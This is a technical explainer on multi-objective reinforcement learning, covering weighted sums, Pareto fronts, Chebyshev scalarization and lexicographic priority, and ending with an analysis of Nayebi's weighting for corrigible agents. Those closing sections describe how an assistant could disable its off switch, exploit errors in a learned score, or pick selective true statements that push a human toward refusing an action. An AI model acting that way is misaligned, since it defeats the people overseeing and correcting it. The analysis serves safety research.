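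The owner could also toss a coin to choose between the single-mineral sites. The average yield would then be (5, 5), which is higher than (4, 4) for both minerals. If the owner accepts the coin toss and cares only about averages, the mixed site is no longer Pareto optimal, and the owner loses nothing by using weights that don't select it.

In the general argument, each policy is plotted as a point, with J1 on the horizontal axis and J2 on the vertical axis. If the agent may randomise, the attainable points form a *convex* set, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. If P is a Pareto optimal point, no point in the quadrant above and to the right of P is attainable, because it would be better on both objectives. The quadrant and the attainable set are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line separates them, and it must pass through P. This line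 can be written as w1 J1 + w2 J2 = c, with the attainable points on the side where the sum is at most c, so P has the highest attainable weighted sum for the weights w1 and w2. Neither weight can be negative, because a large enough increase in that objective would then give some points in the quadrant a sum below c, putting them on the wrong side of the line.

In the mining example, this supporting line is J1 + J2 = 10. It passes through (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), and (4, 4) lies below it.

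The line may be horizontal or vertical, in which case one weight is zero. Lu and colleagues therefore guarantee only that some weights exist that are nonnegative and not all zero. If the attainable set were a round disc, its topmost point would be Pareto optimal, but only a horizontal line would touch the disc there. Qiu and colleagues show that when there are finitely many states, actions and steps, every Pareto optimal policy is best for some strictly positive weights, because the attainable set is a *convex polytope*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. A robot with continuous controls may have a curved front, and its most extreme policies may need a zero weight.

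All of this depends on the set of achievable returns being convex. Mixture policies satisfy this by construction, because they make one random choice at the start and their returns are therefore averages. A *stationary stochastic policy* instead chooses at random each time it visits a state, without regard to what happened earlier. Researchers believed for more than a decade that the returns of these policies form non-convex sets, but Lu and colleagues prove that they form a convex set. They show that if a policy is not best for any weights, small changes to its action probabilities in several states together can move its returns in any direction. Stationary stochastic policies can therefore achieve any returns on the straight line between the returns of two such policies.

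They also point out a shorter argument using visit counts, which mathematicians have known since the 1980s. If a new policy chooses each action in a state in proportion to the average of two policies' visit counts for that state and action, its own visit counts equal those averages. Returns are linear in visit counts, so the new policy's returns are also the average of the two policies' returns.

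### Why recent papers seem to disagree

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write that weighted sums are "limited to the convex regions of the Pareto front". Lu and colleagues conclude that weighted sums are not the bottleneck in finding Pareto optimal policies. These claims don't conflict once we specify which policies each one covers. The table assumes finitely many states and actions, and returns averaged over runs.

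| Policies the agent may use | Attainable returns | Do positive weights reach every Pareto optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no memory | Separate points | Not always |
| Deterministic, with memory | Usually more points, possibly with gaps | Not always |
| One random choice at the start | Convex polytope | Yes |
| A random choice in every state | Convex polytope | Yes |

Lu and colleagues' result belongs in the last row. Ambadkar and colleagues do not name a policy class, and their statement is correct only for the first two rows. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) state in *Divide and Conquer* that the front is convex if policies may be stochastic, but may have concave parts if policies must be deterministic.

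Qiu and colleagues give a small example of a Pareto optimal deterministic policy that no fixed weights make optimal. Four actions give rewards of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3). The last is Pareto optimal among deterministic policies, but (0.5, 0.5) scores higher when the weight on the first objective is 0.5 or less, and (1, 0) scores higher when it is more than 0.5. Choosing (1, 0) with probability 0.3 and (0.5, 0.5) with probability 0.7 gives (0.65, 0.35) on average, which dominates (0.65, 0.3). Every policy that no positive weights make optimal is dominated by some mixture, because positive weights exist that make any policy optimal if it is Pareto optimal among stochastic policies.

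Experiments by Ambadkar and colleagues support the view that weighted sums are often not the reason agents cover the Pareto front poorly. They kept linear weights and looked for other causes. In simulated robot control, the updates that would help different objectives conflicted in 36 to 53% of training steps, and combining the objectives before computing the update cancelled 60 to 65% of the learning signal. They therefore computed and limited each objective's update separately, applied the weights only at the end, and added a penalty for behaving too similarly under different weights. Their agent found broader fronts than earlier methods, so much of the missing coverage on these tasks came from training.

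### When a coin toss is no remedy

The coin toss yields (5, 5) only on average, because each trip brings back 10 kilos of one mineral and none of the other. The owner likes the mixed site because it serves different clients. If those clients need supplies after every trip, one of them will get nothing each time under the coin toss.

As with the robot taxi in the previous section, the result depends on whether one averages before or after applying the owner's utility function u, which assigns a value to each pair of amounts. The *utility of the expected return* is u applied to the average amounts, and the *expected utility of the return* is the average of u over the runs. If u is the smaller of the two amounts, the coin toss is worth 5 by the first calculation and 0 by the second, while the mixed site is worth 4 by both.

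For a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Fixed weights therefore give the coin toss the same value as a guaranteed 5 kilos of each mineral. Under a concave u, a gamble is never worth more than its average outcome, so averaging first can raise the value but never lower it, which favours randomising. Siddique and colleagues apply their fairness function to expected returns, so the advantage they prove for random policies is not a reason to randomise if every run has to be fair.

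The right calculation depends on the period over which the owner adds up the results. Suppose the equipment makes 100 trips a year and the clients count only the yearly totals. The mixed site supplies 400 kilos of each mineral. Tossing a coin to choose between the single-mineral sites supplies 500 of each on average, and both totals reach 400 in about 96% of years. Alternating between those sites is better still, because it supplies exactly 500 of each every year.

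Memory can do the same within a single run. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, an agent can collect a package for a reward of (3, 0) or deliver one for (0, 3), and both actions return it to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deterministic agent without memory gets (30, 0) or (0, 30). An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and get about (15.8, 14.2). However, alternating is impossible if the owner has only one trip to plan.

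Some users also reject randomness on principle. Röpke and colleagues list safety, accountability and interpretability as reasons to prefer deterministic policies, and mention medicine, where a treatment protocol should not depend on chance.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, go further by defining Pareto optimality over the whole distribution of returns, motivated by autonomous driving. The mining example shows why someone might want this. An owner who values the smaller amount on each trip prefers the mixed site to the coin toss, while one who values the total weight prefers the coin toss. A list of candidates based on averages would exclude the mixed site, so the first owner could not choose it.

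### Ties on a flat stretch of the front

Even an owner who accepts randomness may be unable to get the desired mixture by setting weights. With weights that add up to 1, the delivery robot takes the lane if the weight on speed is below about 0.468, creeps if it is between 0.468 and 0.657, and dashes if it is higher. Suppose the owner wants the robot to take the lane on half its runs and creep on the others, for returns of about (6.60, −0.61). This mixture is Pareto optimal, and it maximizes the weighted score when the speed weight is at the boundary near 0.468. But at that weight, every other split between taking the lane and creeping scores the same, including never creeping.

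The front is flat between creeping and the lane, so every policy on that segment is optimal under the same set of weights. Lu and colleagues describe two practical consequences. First, almost all weights lead to a corner of the front, so varying the weights makes the agent jump from one corner to the next. Second, a designer who chooses exactly the weights that produce a tie can't control which of the tied policies the algorithm returns. Most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which makes corners even more likely.

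The package example is an extreme case. Every action's rewards add up to 3, so at equal weights all policies tie, whether they alternate, choose by coin toss or always collect. At any other weights, the agent always collects or always delivers.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) explain in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that each corner of the front belongs to a deterministic policy, and that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ by one action in one state. The lane and creeping policies, for example, differ in what the robot does at the depot. When neighbouring corners tie, the weights therefore usually leave open how often to take each of two actions in a single state. The same kind of tie can make fixed weights fail when the designer wants an objective to reach a minimum level, as a later section explains.

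### Rounding off the front

Lu and colleagues remove the ties by adding the same bonus, α × f, to every objective's reward in each state. Here f is a *strongly concave* function of the action probabilities, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. They use entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus makes the flat stretches of the front curve outwards, so each set of positive weights has exactly one best pair of returns, and these returns change gradually as the weights change.

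In the mining example, the best policy under this bonus chooses each site with probability proportional to e^(score/α). At equal weights the sites score 5, 4 and 5. With α = 1, the policy visits each single-mineral site 42% of the time and the mixed site 16% of the time, yielding about (4.84, 4.84) on average. Raising the weight on the first mineral to 0.55 changes the average yield to about (6.85, 2.87). Without the bonus, the same change in weight would result in a yield of (10, 0).

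The first of these results is worse than (5, 5) on both minerals because the bonus rewards visits to an inferior site. A smaller α reduces this loss but makes the weights harder to use. With α = 0.1, equal weights give almost exactly (5, 5), but a weight of 0.51 gives about (8.8, 1.2).

Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off in training. They tested their method on four simulated walking and running tasks, with five random seeds each, and it achieved higher average returns than two earlier weighted-sum methods. On a one-legged hopping robot, a larger α made learning faster and steadier, but final performance fell at α = 0.8. All the weights in these experiments were fairly close to equal, so the experiments did not test weights near zero.

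The bonus rewards randomness, so it does not help an owner who needs both minerals from every trip.

### Chebyshev scalarization

*Chebyshev scalarization* replaces the weighted sum with the largest weighted shortfall. The designer first finds the best value each objective can reach on its own, which is 10 kilos for each mineral. For each policy, the designer multiplies each objective's shortfall from that value by the objective's weight and takes the larger of the two results as the policy's score. The designer then chooses the policy with the lowest score.

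| Policy | Average returns | Largest weighted shortfall at w = (0.5, 0.5) | Largest weighted shortfall at w = (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site | (10, 0) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Mixed site | (4, 4) | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Second site | (0, 10) | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Even coin toss | (5, 5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| First site with probability 0.7, second with 0.3 | (7, 3) | 3.5 | 2.1 |

If the owner must pick one site, the rule selects the mixed site whenever the weight on the first mineral is between 0.375 and 0.625, which includes equal weights. No weighted sum could select that site. If the owner may randomise, the rule selects average returns of (10 w1, 10 w2), so each weighting gives a different point on the flat stretch. An owner who cares about the result of each trip must exclude random policies before applying the rule to averages, or it will select the coin toss again.

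Qiu and colleagues prove that this rule, with positive weights, can reach every Pareto optimal policy, whether or not the agent may randomise. They also prove that it can select policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal, even when all the weights are positive. Suppose a richer seam at the first site would yield (20, 0). The best values are now 20 and 10, and with equal weights the old seam and the richer seam both have a largest weighted shortfall of 5, although the richer seam dominates the old one.

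There are two ways to break such ties. The *augmented* version adds a small multiple of the total weighted shortfall. With a multiple of 0.1, the old seam scores 6 and the richer one 5.5, so the agent chooses the richer one. The *smooth* version replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which counts every shortfall but depends mostly on the largest. Qiu and colleagues show that the smooth version with positive weights selects only Pareto optimal policies. A deterministic agent can still reach all of them if the smoothing is slight enough.

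The richer seam also raises the mixed site's largest weighted shortfall from 3 to 8, so the mixed site is no longer chosen, even though the owner's opinion of it has not changed. Röpke and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing each shortfall by the difference between that objective's best and worst values. The mixed site then scores 0.4, against 0.5 for each of the others, and is chosen again. The outcome still depends on which options are available, as it did with Peitler and Schlag's rule.

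Chebyshev scalarization is also harder to train, because the largest shortfall is not a sum of step-by-step rewards. Qiu and colleagues address this with a second set of weights that changes during learning. After each round, these weights increase for the objectives with the largest weighted shortfalls, and the agent finds the best policy for the resulting weighted sum. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of runs needed to come within ε of the best result grows as 1/ε². In another version, the agent explores once without weights and uses the same data to compute a policy for any weights a user supplies.

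This algorithm still maximises a weighted sum in each round, so once it has learned the yields of the three mining sites, it never chooses the mixed one. The average yield of its mixture approaches (5, 5), which is useless to an owner who needs (4, 4) from each trip. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to design an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies.

Guarantees are usually weaker with neural networks. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) use Chebyshev weights to explore *Pareto-stationary* policies, and they bound the number of samples this takes. No small adjustment to a Pareto-stationary policy can improve all objectives at once, but a large change could, so the policy may still be far from Pareto optimal.

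### Finding the whole front

A designer can also compute the whole Pareto front and let the owner choose from it, which avoids having to state weights. If the agent may randomise and the environment is small and fully known, the method of Li and colleagues finds the front exactly. It starts at one corner of the front, found by optimising for any set of positive weights. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from this corner by one action in one state, discards the dominated ones, and works out which flat faces of the front meet at the corner. It repeats this from the other corners of those faces until no new corners appear, which takes as many rounds as the front has corners. Sampling many weights instead could easily miss some of the smaller faces.

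Röpke and colleagues developed Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which works for any class of policies, including deterministic policies with memory. It repeatedly checks whether some policy beats a given pair of returns on every objective. In the mining example, it starts with the best policy for each mineral, whose returns are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and checks whether any site beats (0, 0) on both. The mixed site does, so (4, 4) joins the front. Any undiscovered Pareto optimal site must now beat either (4, 0) or (0, 4) on both minerals. No site does, so the front is complete after three checks.

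At every stage, IPRO gives an upper limit on how far any undiscovered Pareto optimal policy can be from those already found. If each objective has a range of 10 and the user accepts an error of 1, it needs at most 10² − 9² = 19 questions for two objectives and 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 for four. These guarantees assume correct answers. For deterministic policies with memory, answering even one question is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Röpke and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to answer the questions, using the augmented Chebyshev rule, and added a procedure that repairs the search when later results reveal an earlier mistake.

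They compared IPRO with two methods based on weighted sums, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning, and with Pareto Conditioned Networks, a method built for deterministic environments. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades treasure against fuel, and the front has concave stretches. In Minecart, an agent collects two ores while saving fuel, and the front is convex by design. In MO-Reacher, an agent must stay close to four balls at once, and the front is mostly convex. For each method, the table shows the largest gap between any Pareto optimal policy's returns and the closest returns the method found, averaged over five runs, so lower is better. IPRO appears three times because they paired it with three standard learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN.

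| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS (weighted sums) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning (weighted sums) | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The results in the first two columns closely match the theory. Weighted sums did worst where the front has concave stretches and best where it is convex. The results in the last column depend more on the learning algorithm, since IPRO came first with A2C and second to last with DQN. The true front is not known for every task, so the team estimated it by pooling what all the methods found. The distances may be too small if every method missed the same policies. IPRO tends to need more training data because it learns one policy at a time, while its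 competitors learn many together.

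## Giving one objective strict priority over another

Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that fixed weights cannot reproduce strict priority, or lexicographic order, over every policy. Fixed weights can still rank the right policy first, but this requires one weight to exceed the other by a large enough margin, called the *weight gap*.

Suppose an agent can choose between policies with returns (J1, J2) of (10, 0), (9.9, 50) and (0, 0). If J1 has strict priority, the agent should choose (10, 0). Let r = w1/w2, so a policy's score is r J1 + J2. Switching from (10, 0) to (9.9, 50) lowers the score by 0.1r and raises it by 50, so (10, 0) scores highest only if r is greater than 500.

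In general, let R be the difference between the highest and lowest values of J2, and let δ be the smallest nonzero difference in J1 between any two policies. When one policy has a higher J1 than another, it gains at least rδ in score from J1 and loses at most R from J2. If r is greater than R/δ, the policy with the higher J1 therefore always scores higher, and J2 matters only between policies that tie on J1. Here R/δ = 50/0.1 = 500.

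The rule is sufficient, but it often requires a larger weight than necessary. If the delivery robot's owner puts safety first, the robot should take the lane. Speed returns range from 0 to 9 and the smallest difference in safety is 1.22, so the rule requires a safety weight at least 7.4 times the speed weight. But a ratio of 1.14 is enough to make the robot take the lane, because creeping is only 1.39 better on speed. A designer who knows the ranges but not the individual policies has to use the larger ratio.

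The gaps between weights multiply as objectives are added. If three objectives each take whole values from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 work, and the score is a three-digit number whose first digit is the value of the most important objective. Each further objective adds a digit. A standard double-precision number stores only about 16 significant digits, so with more than about 16 objectives, rounding erases the least important ones from the score.

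### Where the weight gap stops working

At a ratio of 600, the three policies score 6,000, 5,990 and 0. If the agent may also choose between them at random, a mixture's score is a weighted average of these numbers, so (10, 0) still ranks first, but the rest of the ranking is no longer lexicographic. An even mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 0) returns (5, 0). A mixture that follows (9.9, 50) with probability 0.505 and (0, 0) otherwise returns (4.9995, 25.25). The first mixture ranks higher under strict priority, but it scores 3,000 and the second scores about 3,025.

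To rank this pair correctly, the ratio would have to exceed 25.25/0.0005 = 50,500. Other mixtures are even closer on J1, so every finite ratio misranks some pair. This matters if training never finds (10, 0) and the agent ends up with an imperfect policy.

When the agent's options vary continuously, even the policy that maximizes the weighted sum can slightly violate strict priority. Suppose the agent picks a number x between 0 and 1 and gets J1 = 1 − x² and J2 = x. Strict priority for J1 requires x = 0. If r is the ratio of J1's weight to J2's, the weighted sum r(1 − x²) + x is highest at x = 1/(2r), which is never 0. At a ratio of 500, the agent picks x = 0.001 and loses one millionth of a unit of J1, which most owners would accept.

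A weaker guarantee holds in every case. If the agent maximizes r J1 + J2, r times its loss on J1 cannot exceed its gain on J2, which is at most R. Its loss on J1 is therefore at most R/r. A designer who knows how much loss on J1 is tolerable can use this bound to choose r without knowing δ.

### Equivalent weights in operations research

Operations researchers studied the same problem decades ago. They call strict priority *preemptive* and call weights that lead to the same solutions as strict priority *equivalent weights*. *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (Sherali, 1982) characterised such weights and studied how to compute them. *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (Sherali and Soyster, 1983) examined how strict priority relates to weighted sums and gave counterexamples. The choice of x above is a simple case in which no equivalent weights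 exist.

Weights that enforce strict priority exist for linear programs, in which the objectives and constraints are linear. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems with a Single Upper-Level Variable*, give an explicit bound for problems scaled so that all coefficients are whole numbers. In this bound, Δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square submatrix of the constraint matrix, and c is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective. For any N of at least 3Δc, the weights 1, N, N² and so on, from the least important objective upwards, give exactly the lexicographic solutions.

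The proof again compares a smallest gap with a largest range. From any solution that is not lexicographically best, the agent can improve by moving in a direction whose entries are whole numbers no larger than Δ. This move improves the most important objective that changes by at least 1 and worsens each less important one by at most N/3. In shortest-path problems, Δ is 1. If each objective's coefficients add up to at most 20, N = 60 is then enough, and three objectives get weights of 3,600, 60 and 1.

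Sugishita and Carvalho's weights do not depend on the constraints' right-hand sides, which hold quantities such as budgets and demands. They report that the weights in earlier results lacked this property. Planning with known transition probabilities is a linear program in the visit counts, and its right-hand side is the distribution of starting states. A planning agent can therefore use one set of weights from every starting state.

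However, the numbers can be enormous. In a ten-state task whose coefficients have three decimal places, scaling the coefficients to whole numbers can make Δ as large as 10³⁰. The bound then proves that suitable weights exist but helps little in choosing them. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev note that searching for correct weights can be very time-consuming. The traditional alternative is to solve one linear program per objective, in order of priority, restricting each to the solutions that are best for the higher-priority objectives.

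### Learning in order of priority

A learning agent can also handle the objectives in order of priority, without any weight gap. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adapts Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from taking each action in each state and acting well afterwards. The adapted version keeps a separate table of estimates for each objective and repeats the following steps.

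1. In the current state, the agent finds the highest estimate for the most important objective and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance τ.
2. It applies the same filter to the remaining actions with the next objective, and so on down the list.
3. It picks at random among the actions that are left. Occasionally it ignores the filters and tries any action, so that it keeps exploring.
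4. It observes the rewards and the next state, then updates every table. The new estimate for an objective combines the reward just received with the best discounted estimate in the next state, counting only actions that pass the filters of all more important objectives.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The task must have finitely many states and actions. Rewards must be bounded. Either every discount factor is below 1 or every policy eventually ends the task. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions, for any objective in any state. This last condition makes sense only if exact ties are excluded, since a tie would reduce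 the limit to zero, and the lower objectives influence the policy only when there are ties.

The tolerance, τ, is hard to set. Suppose safety comes first for the delivery robot. In the depot, taking the lane at once is worth 5.90 in speed, and waiting one step first is worth 5.31. Both are perfectly safe, so the robot can distinguish them only if τ is below 0.59, the difference in speed. With a tolerance of 1, it would treat them as equally good and waste time in the depot. With a tolerance of 1.3, it would ignore a safety loss of 1.22 and creep through the crowd. The designer would need to know these values in advance, but the robot is still trying to learn them.

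If τ is too large, the return on each of the two most important objectives is still, in the long run, at most τ/(1 − γ) below its value under the lexicographically optimal policy, where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 1. The third objective has no such bound. Suppose one action is worth (10, 5, 100) and another (9.95, 6, 0). Strict priority selects the first action. With a tolerance of 0.1, both actions pass the first filter, but the second filter keeps only (9.95, 6, 0), and the agent loses 100 on the third objective.

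For neural networks and continuous actions, Skalse and colleagues adjust the policy directly. The agent improves the most important objective fastest and each lower one more slowly, provided that no higher objective gets noticeably worse. Lagrange multipliers, which the next section explains, enforce this condition. Each update follows a weighted sum whose weights the algorithm keeps changing, so the weights form a training schedule. Skalse and colleagues note that their algorithms aim for a safe final policy but do not keep the agent safe while it learns.

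An agent that converges in the long run can still lose reward while it learns. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, bound this loss for tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They measure it as *regret*, the total shortfall over all episodes compared with the optimal policy. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

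The bound is weaker for lower-priority objectives. For the objective in position i of the priority order, it contains the factor 1 + λ + ... + λ^(i−1), where λ measures how strongly the objectives conflict. If λ is 10, the factors for the top three objectives are 1, 11 and 111. If the task is only approximately linear, the bound gains a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the average shortfall may never disappear.

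### Thresholds and gradient projections

Many owners want a less strict priority, in which the important objective matters only up to some level. *Thresholded lexicographic order* treats all values above an objective's threshold as equal and then compares the next objective. Algorithms that adapt Q-learning to this order have existed since 1998, but they have no convergence guarantee, as Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which computes an action's value from the best value in the next state, and this equation does not hold with thresholds.

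One known failure occurs when the agent collects the thresholded reward along the way, because the algorithm compares only future rewards with the threshold and ignores what the agent has already earned. Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a common kind of task, where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way.

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10, the threshold is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. Only the last step is worth 10, while the step before it is worth 9 and the one before that 8.1. Because the earlier steps fall below the threshold, the agent takes the fastest route to the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable is worth 10 and meets the threshold, so the agent can avoid bad tiles forever without reaching the goal.

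Another version replaces thresholds with slack, the amount by which an objective may fall short of its best value. It converges if the slack is small enough, but Tercan and Prabhu note that slack this small usually can't express what users want.

Tercan and Prabhu propose working with gradients instead. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves the objective fastest. If the important objective has gradient (1, 0) and the lesser one has gradient (−1, 1), following the lesser gradient would harm the important objective. The closest harmless direction is (0, 1), which leaves the important objective unchanged to a first approximation. But real updates have a finite size, so if the important objective is curved, even a step in this direction can make it worse. They therefore tilt the direction towards the important objective's gradient, by an angle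 that the designer sets.

Their method solved both kinds of maze on which thresholded Q-learning fails, though not reliably. Seven of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time when the main objective was to avoid bad tiles, and 4 of 10 did when it was to reach the goal.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the projection without the extra tilt, so the designer has one fewer setting to choose. At each update, the algorithm picks a random position in the priority order and looks for the direction closest to that objective's gradient that doesn't harm any higher-priority objective. If no such direction exists, it moves up the order and tries again. Picking the position at random ensures that every objective gets some training.

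In a test on a simulated map, the agent had to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. LPPG-RL achieved all three. The earlier methods of Tercan and Prabhu and of Skalse and colleagues earned more reward for reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, as did LPPG-RL without the random choice. When two goals were side by side behind the obstacle, swapping their priorities changed which route around the obstacle the agent preferred.

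The convergence theorem for LPPG-RL is weaker than these results might suggest. The algorithm may converge to a local optimum, which small changes cannot improve but large ones might. The theorem also limits the size of each update in proportion to how well the chosen direction agrees with every gradient. In the example above, the direction (0, 1) is at right angles to the gradient (1, 0), so the permitted step is zero. This is a serious limitation because priorities matter most when objectives conflict, as they do here.

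### A weighting designed to keep an agent correctable

Companies also write priority rankings in words. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026). Such a ranking contains no utilities or weights from which anyone could prove that a model will follow it.

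*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) provides both, and a proof. The goal is *corrigibility*, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. The basic setting is a one-round game in which an AI assistant observes part of the situation and may send a message to a human. The assistant can then act at once, which disables its off switch; propose the action and wait; or shut itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or shuts the assistant down.

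The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. Nayebi does not give values for the weights. The last column lists one set that satisfies the theorem when B = 1.

| Utility | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| U1, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself off | 60 |
| U2, switch access | 0 if the expected chance that the off switch works stays the same, down to −1 as it changes | 40 |
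| U3, truthfulness | 1 if every statement in the message is true, −1 otherwise | 30 |
| U4, low impact | 0 if the expected value of a set of other goals stays the same, down to −1 as it changes | 25 |
| U5, task | Between −B and B, depending on how useful the outcome is | 1 |

The weights must decrease from w1 to w5 and satisfy three gap conditions. In the third, c is the size of the smallest possible violation of low impact, which is 0.1 here.

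- w1 > w3 + w4/2 + B w5. In the example, 60 > 43.5.
- w3 > w4/2 + B w5. In the example, 30 > 13.5.
- w4 > 2B w5/c. In the example, 25 > 20.

Each condition comes from a worst-case comparison. If the assistant acts without approval, it scores at most −60 + 30 + 1 = −29, even if its message is true, its impact is zero and the task goes perfectly. If it waits, it scores at least 60 − 30 − 25 − 1 = 4, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task. Waiting is therefore better by at least 33. The same method shows that replacing a lie with a true statement gains at least 33. Avoiding the mildest impact violation gains 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 and lowers the task score by at most 2, so the net gain is at least 0.5. Switch access needs no gap of its own, because waiting never disables the switch.

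Every optimal policy therefore waits, tells the truth, has no impact on the other goals and, within these limits, does the task as well as possible. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the weights do not rank other policies lexicographically. An assistant that always waits, tells the truth and has no impact, but gets the worst task result, scores 60 + 30 − 1 = 89. Another that gets the best task result but acts without approval in 1% of cases averages 89.15, even with the full penalties for switch access and impact in those cases. Strict priority for deference would rank the first assistant higher. If training stops before it reaches the optimum, the weights may therefore favour the less obedient of two assistants.

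Obedience does not guarantee good results either. Nayebi describes a task worth −2 if the assistant carries it out and −1 if the human shuts the assistant down. If the human always approves, a perfectly corrigible assistant produces −2 every time. The theorem guarantees that expected task utility is not negative only if the human shuts the assistant down whenever that is the better option and shutdown is not harmful on average.

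### How much error the proof tolerates

In practice, a developer would have to learn the utilities from data, and the assistant would not find the exact optimum. Let ε be the amount by which the policy falls short of the best possible score, plus four times the largest error in the learned score. Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, shutting itself off, lying or having an impact is at most ε times the sum of the reciprocals of the three margins. With the example weights, the sum is 1/33 + 1/33 + 1/0.5, or about 2.06.

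To keep the probability of failure below 1%, ε must be below about 0.0049. Even if the assistant plans perfectly, the learned score must then be accurate to within 0.0012 on a range from −156 to 91, or about one part in 200,000. Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the 0.5 margin on impact. Increasing w4 widens this margin, but w1, w2 and w3 must then increase too, and a larger score is harder to estimate to the same absolute accuracy.

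The error must also stay within this limit in every possible situation. Nayebi states the result in terms of mean-squared error in the abstract, but the proof uses the largest error. A learned score that is wrong by 100 in one situation out of a million, and right everywhere else, has a mean-squared error of only 0.01, but an assistant that searches for high scores may seek out that situation.

Nayebi argues that the remaining work is ordinary machine learning and suggests a way to estimate each utility in current language models. For example, checks of factual accuracy could estimate truthfulness, and distances between a model's internal representations could estimate low impact. Some of these estimates work better than others. It is easy to observe whether the assistant waited, but the truth of a statement can depend on facts that neither the assistant nor the human can see. An assistant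 can avoid the risk of saying something false by saying nothing, since an empty message scores 1 for truthfulness.

The impact condition is the most fragile because it requires violations to have a minimum size above zero. If the smallest violation is 0.001 instead of 0.1, w4 has to exceed 2,000. If violations can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough. With a weight of 25, for example, the penalty for any violation smaller than 0.08 is less than the 2 units the assistant might gain on the task. Nayebi assumes that impact takes only finitely many values. That assumption is reasonable for a small game with a fixed list of observations and messages, but distances between internal representations vary continuously. A designer could round small impacts down to zero, but the assistant could then cause any number of them without penalty.

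The proof also assumes that the assistant can always find a true message that leads to zero impact. This may be impossible if the approved action affects the other goals. Suppose approval would lead to an impact of 0.5 and a shutdown would lead to none. The difference is worth 12.5 points, far more than the task. The assistant would then benefit from choosing true statements that make the human more likely to refuse. Nayebi includes truthfulness partly so that the assistant has no reason to talk people into an unwarranted shutdown, but it could still do so by being selective about which true statements it makes.

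### Extending the proof to many rounds

Nayebi also proves a theorem for a game with T rounds, in which the assistant can create agents that inherit its five utilities. The assistant maximises the total of its scores, discounted by a factor γ per round. A correction in one round, such as waiting instead of acting, can change the scores in all later rounds. Each margin must therefore exceed the largest possible discounted loss from later rounds, which is 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Here M = w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 + B w5 is the largest possible size of one round's score.

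This condition requires a very low discount factor. The margin on impact is always smaller than w4, and M is more than 4w4 because the four largest weights are all at least w4. The margin can therefore exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ) only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two rounds away at most at about 1% of its size. For the example weights, the limit on γ is about 0.0016, but the delivery robot's discount factor is 0.9.

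Nayebi's own limit on γ is 1/3, because Nayebi allows w4 to grow without counting the growth of the weights above it. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means capping them at fixed bounds. Clipping cannot help once γ reaches 1/2. If every round's score lies between −M and M, a correction can gain at most 2M in its own round, but the margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2M when γ ≥ 1/2.

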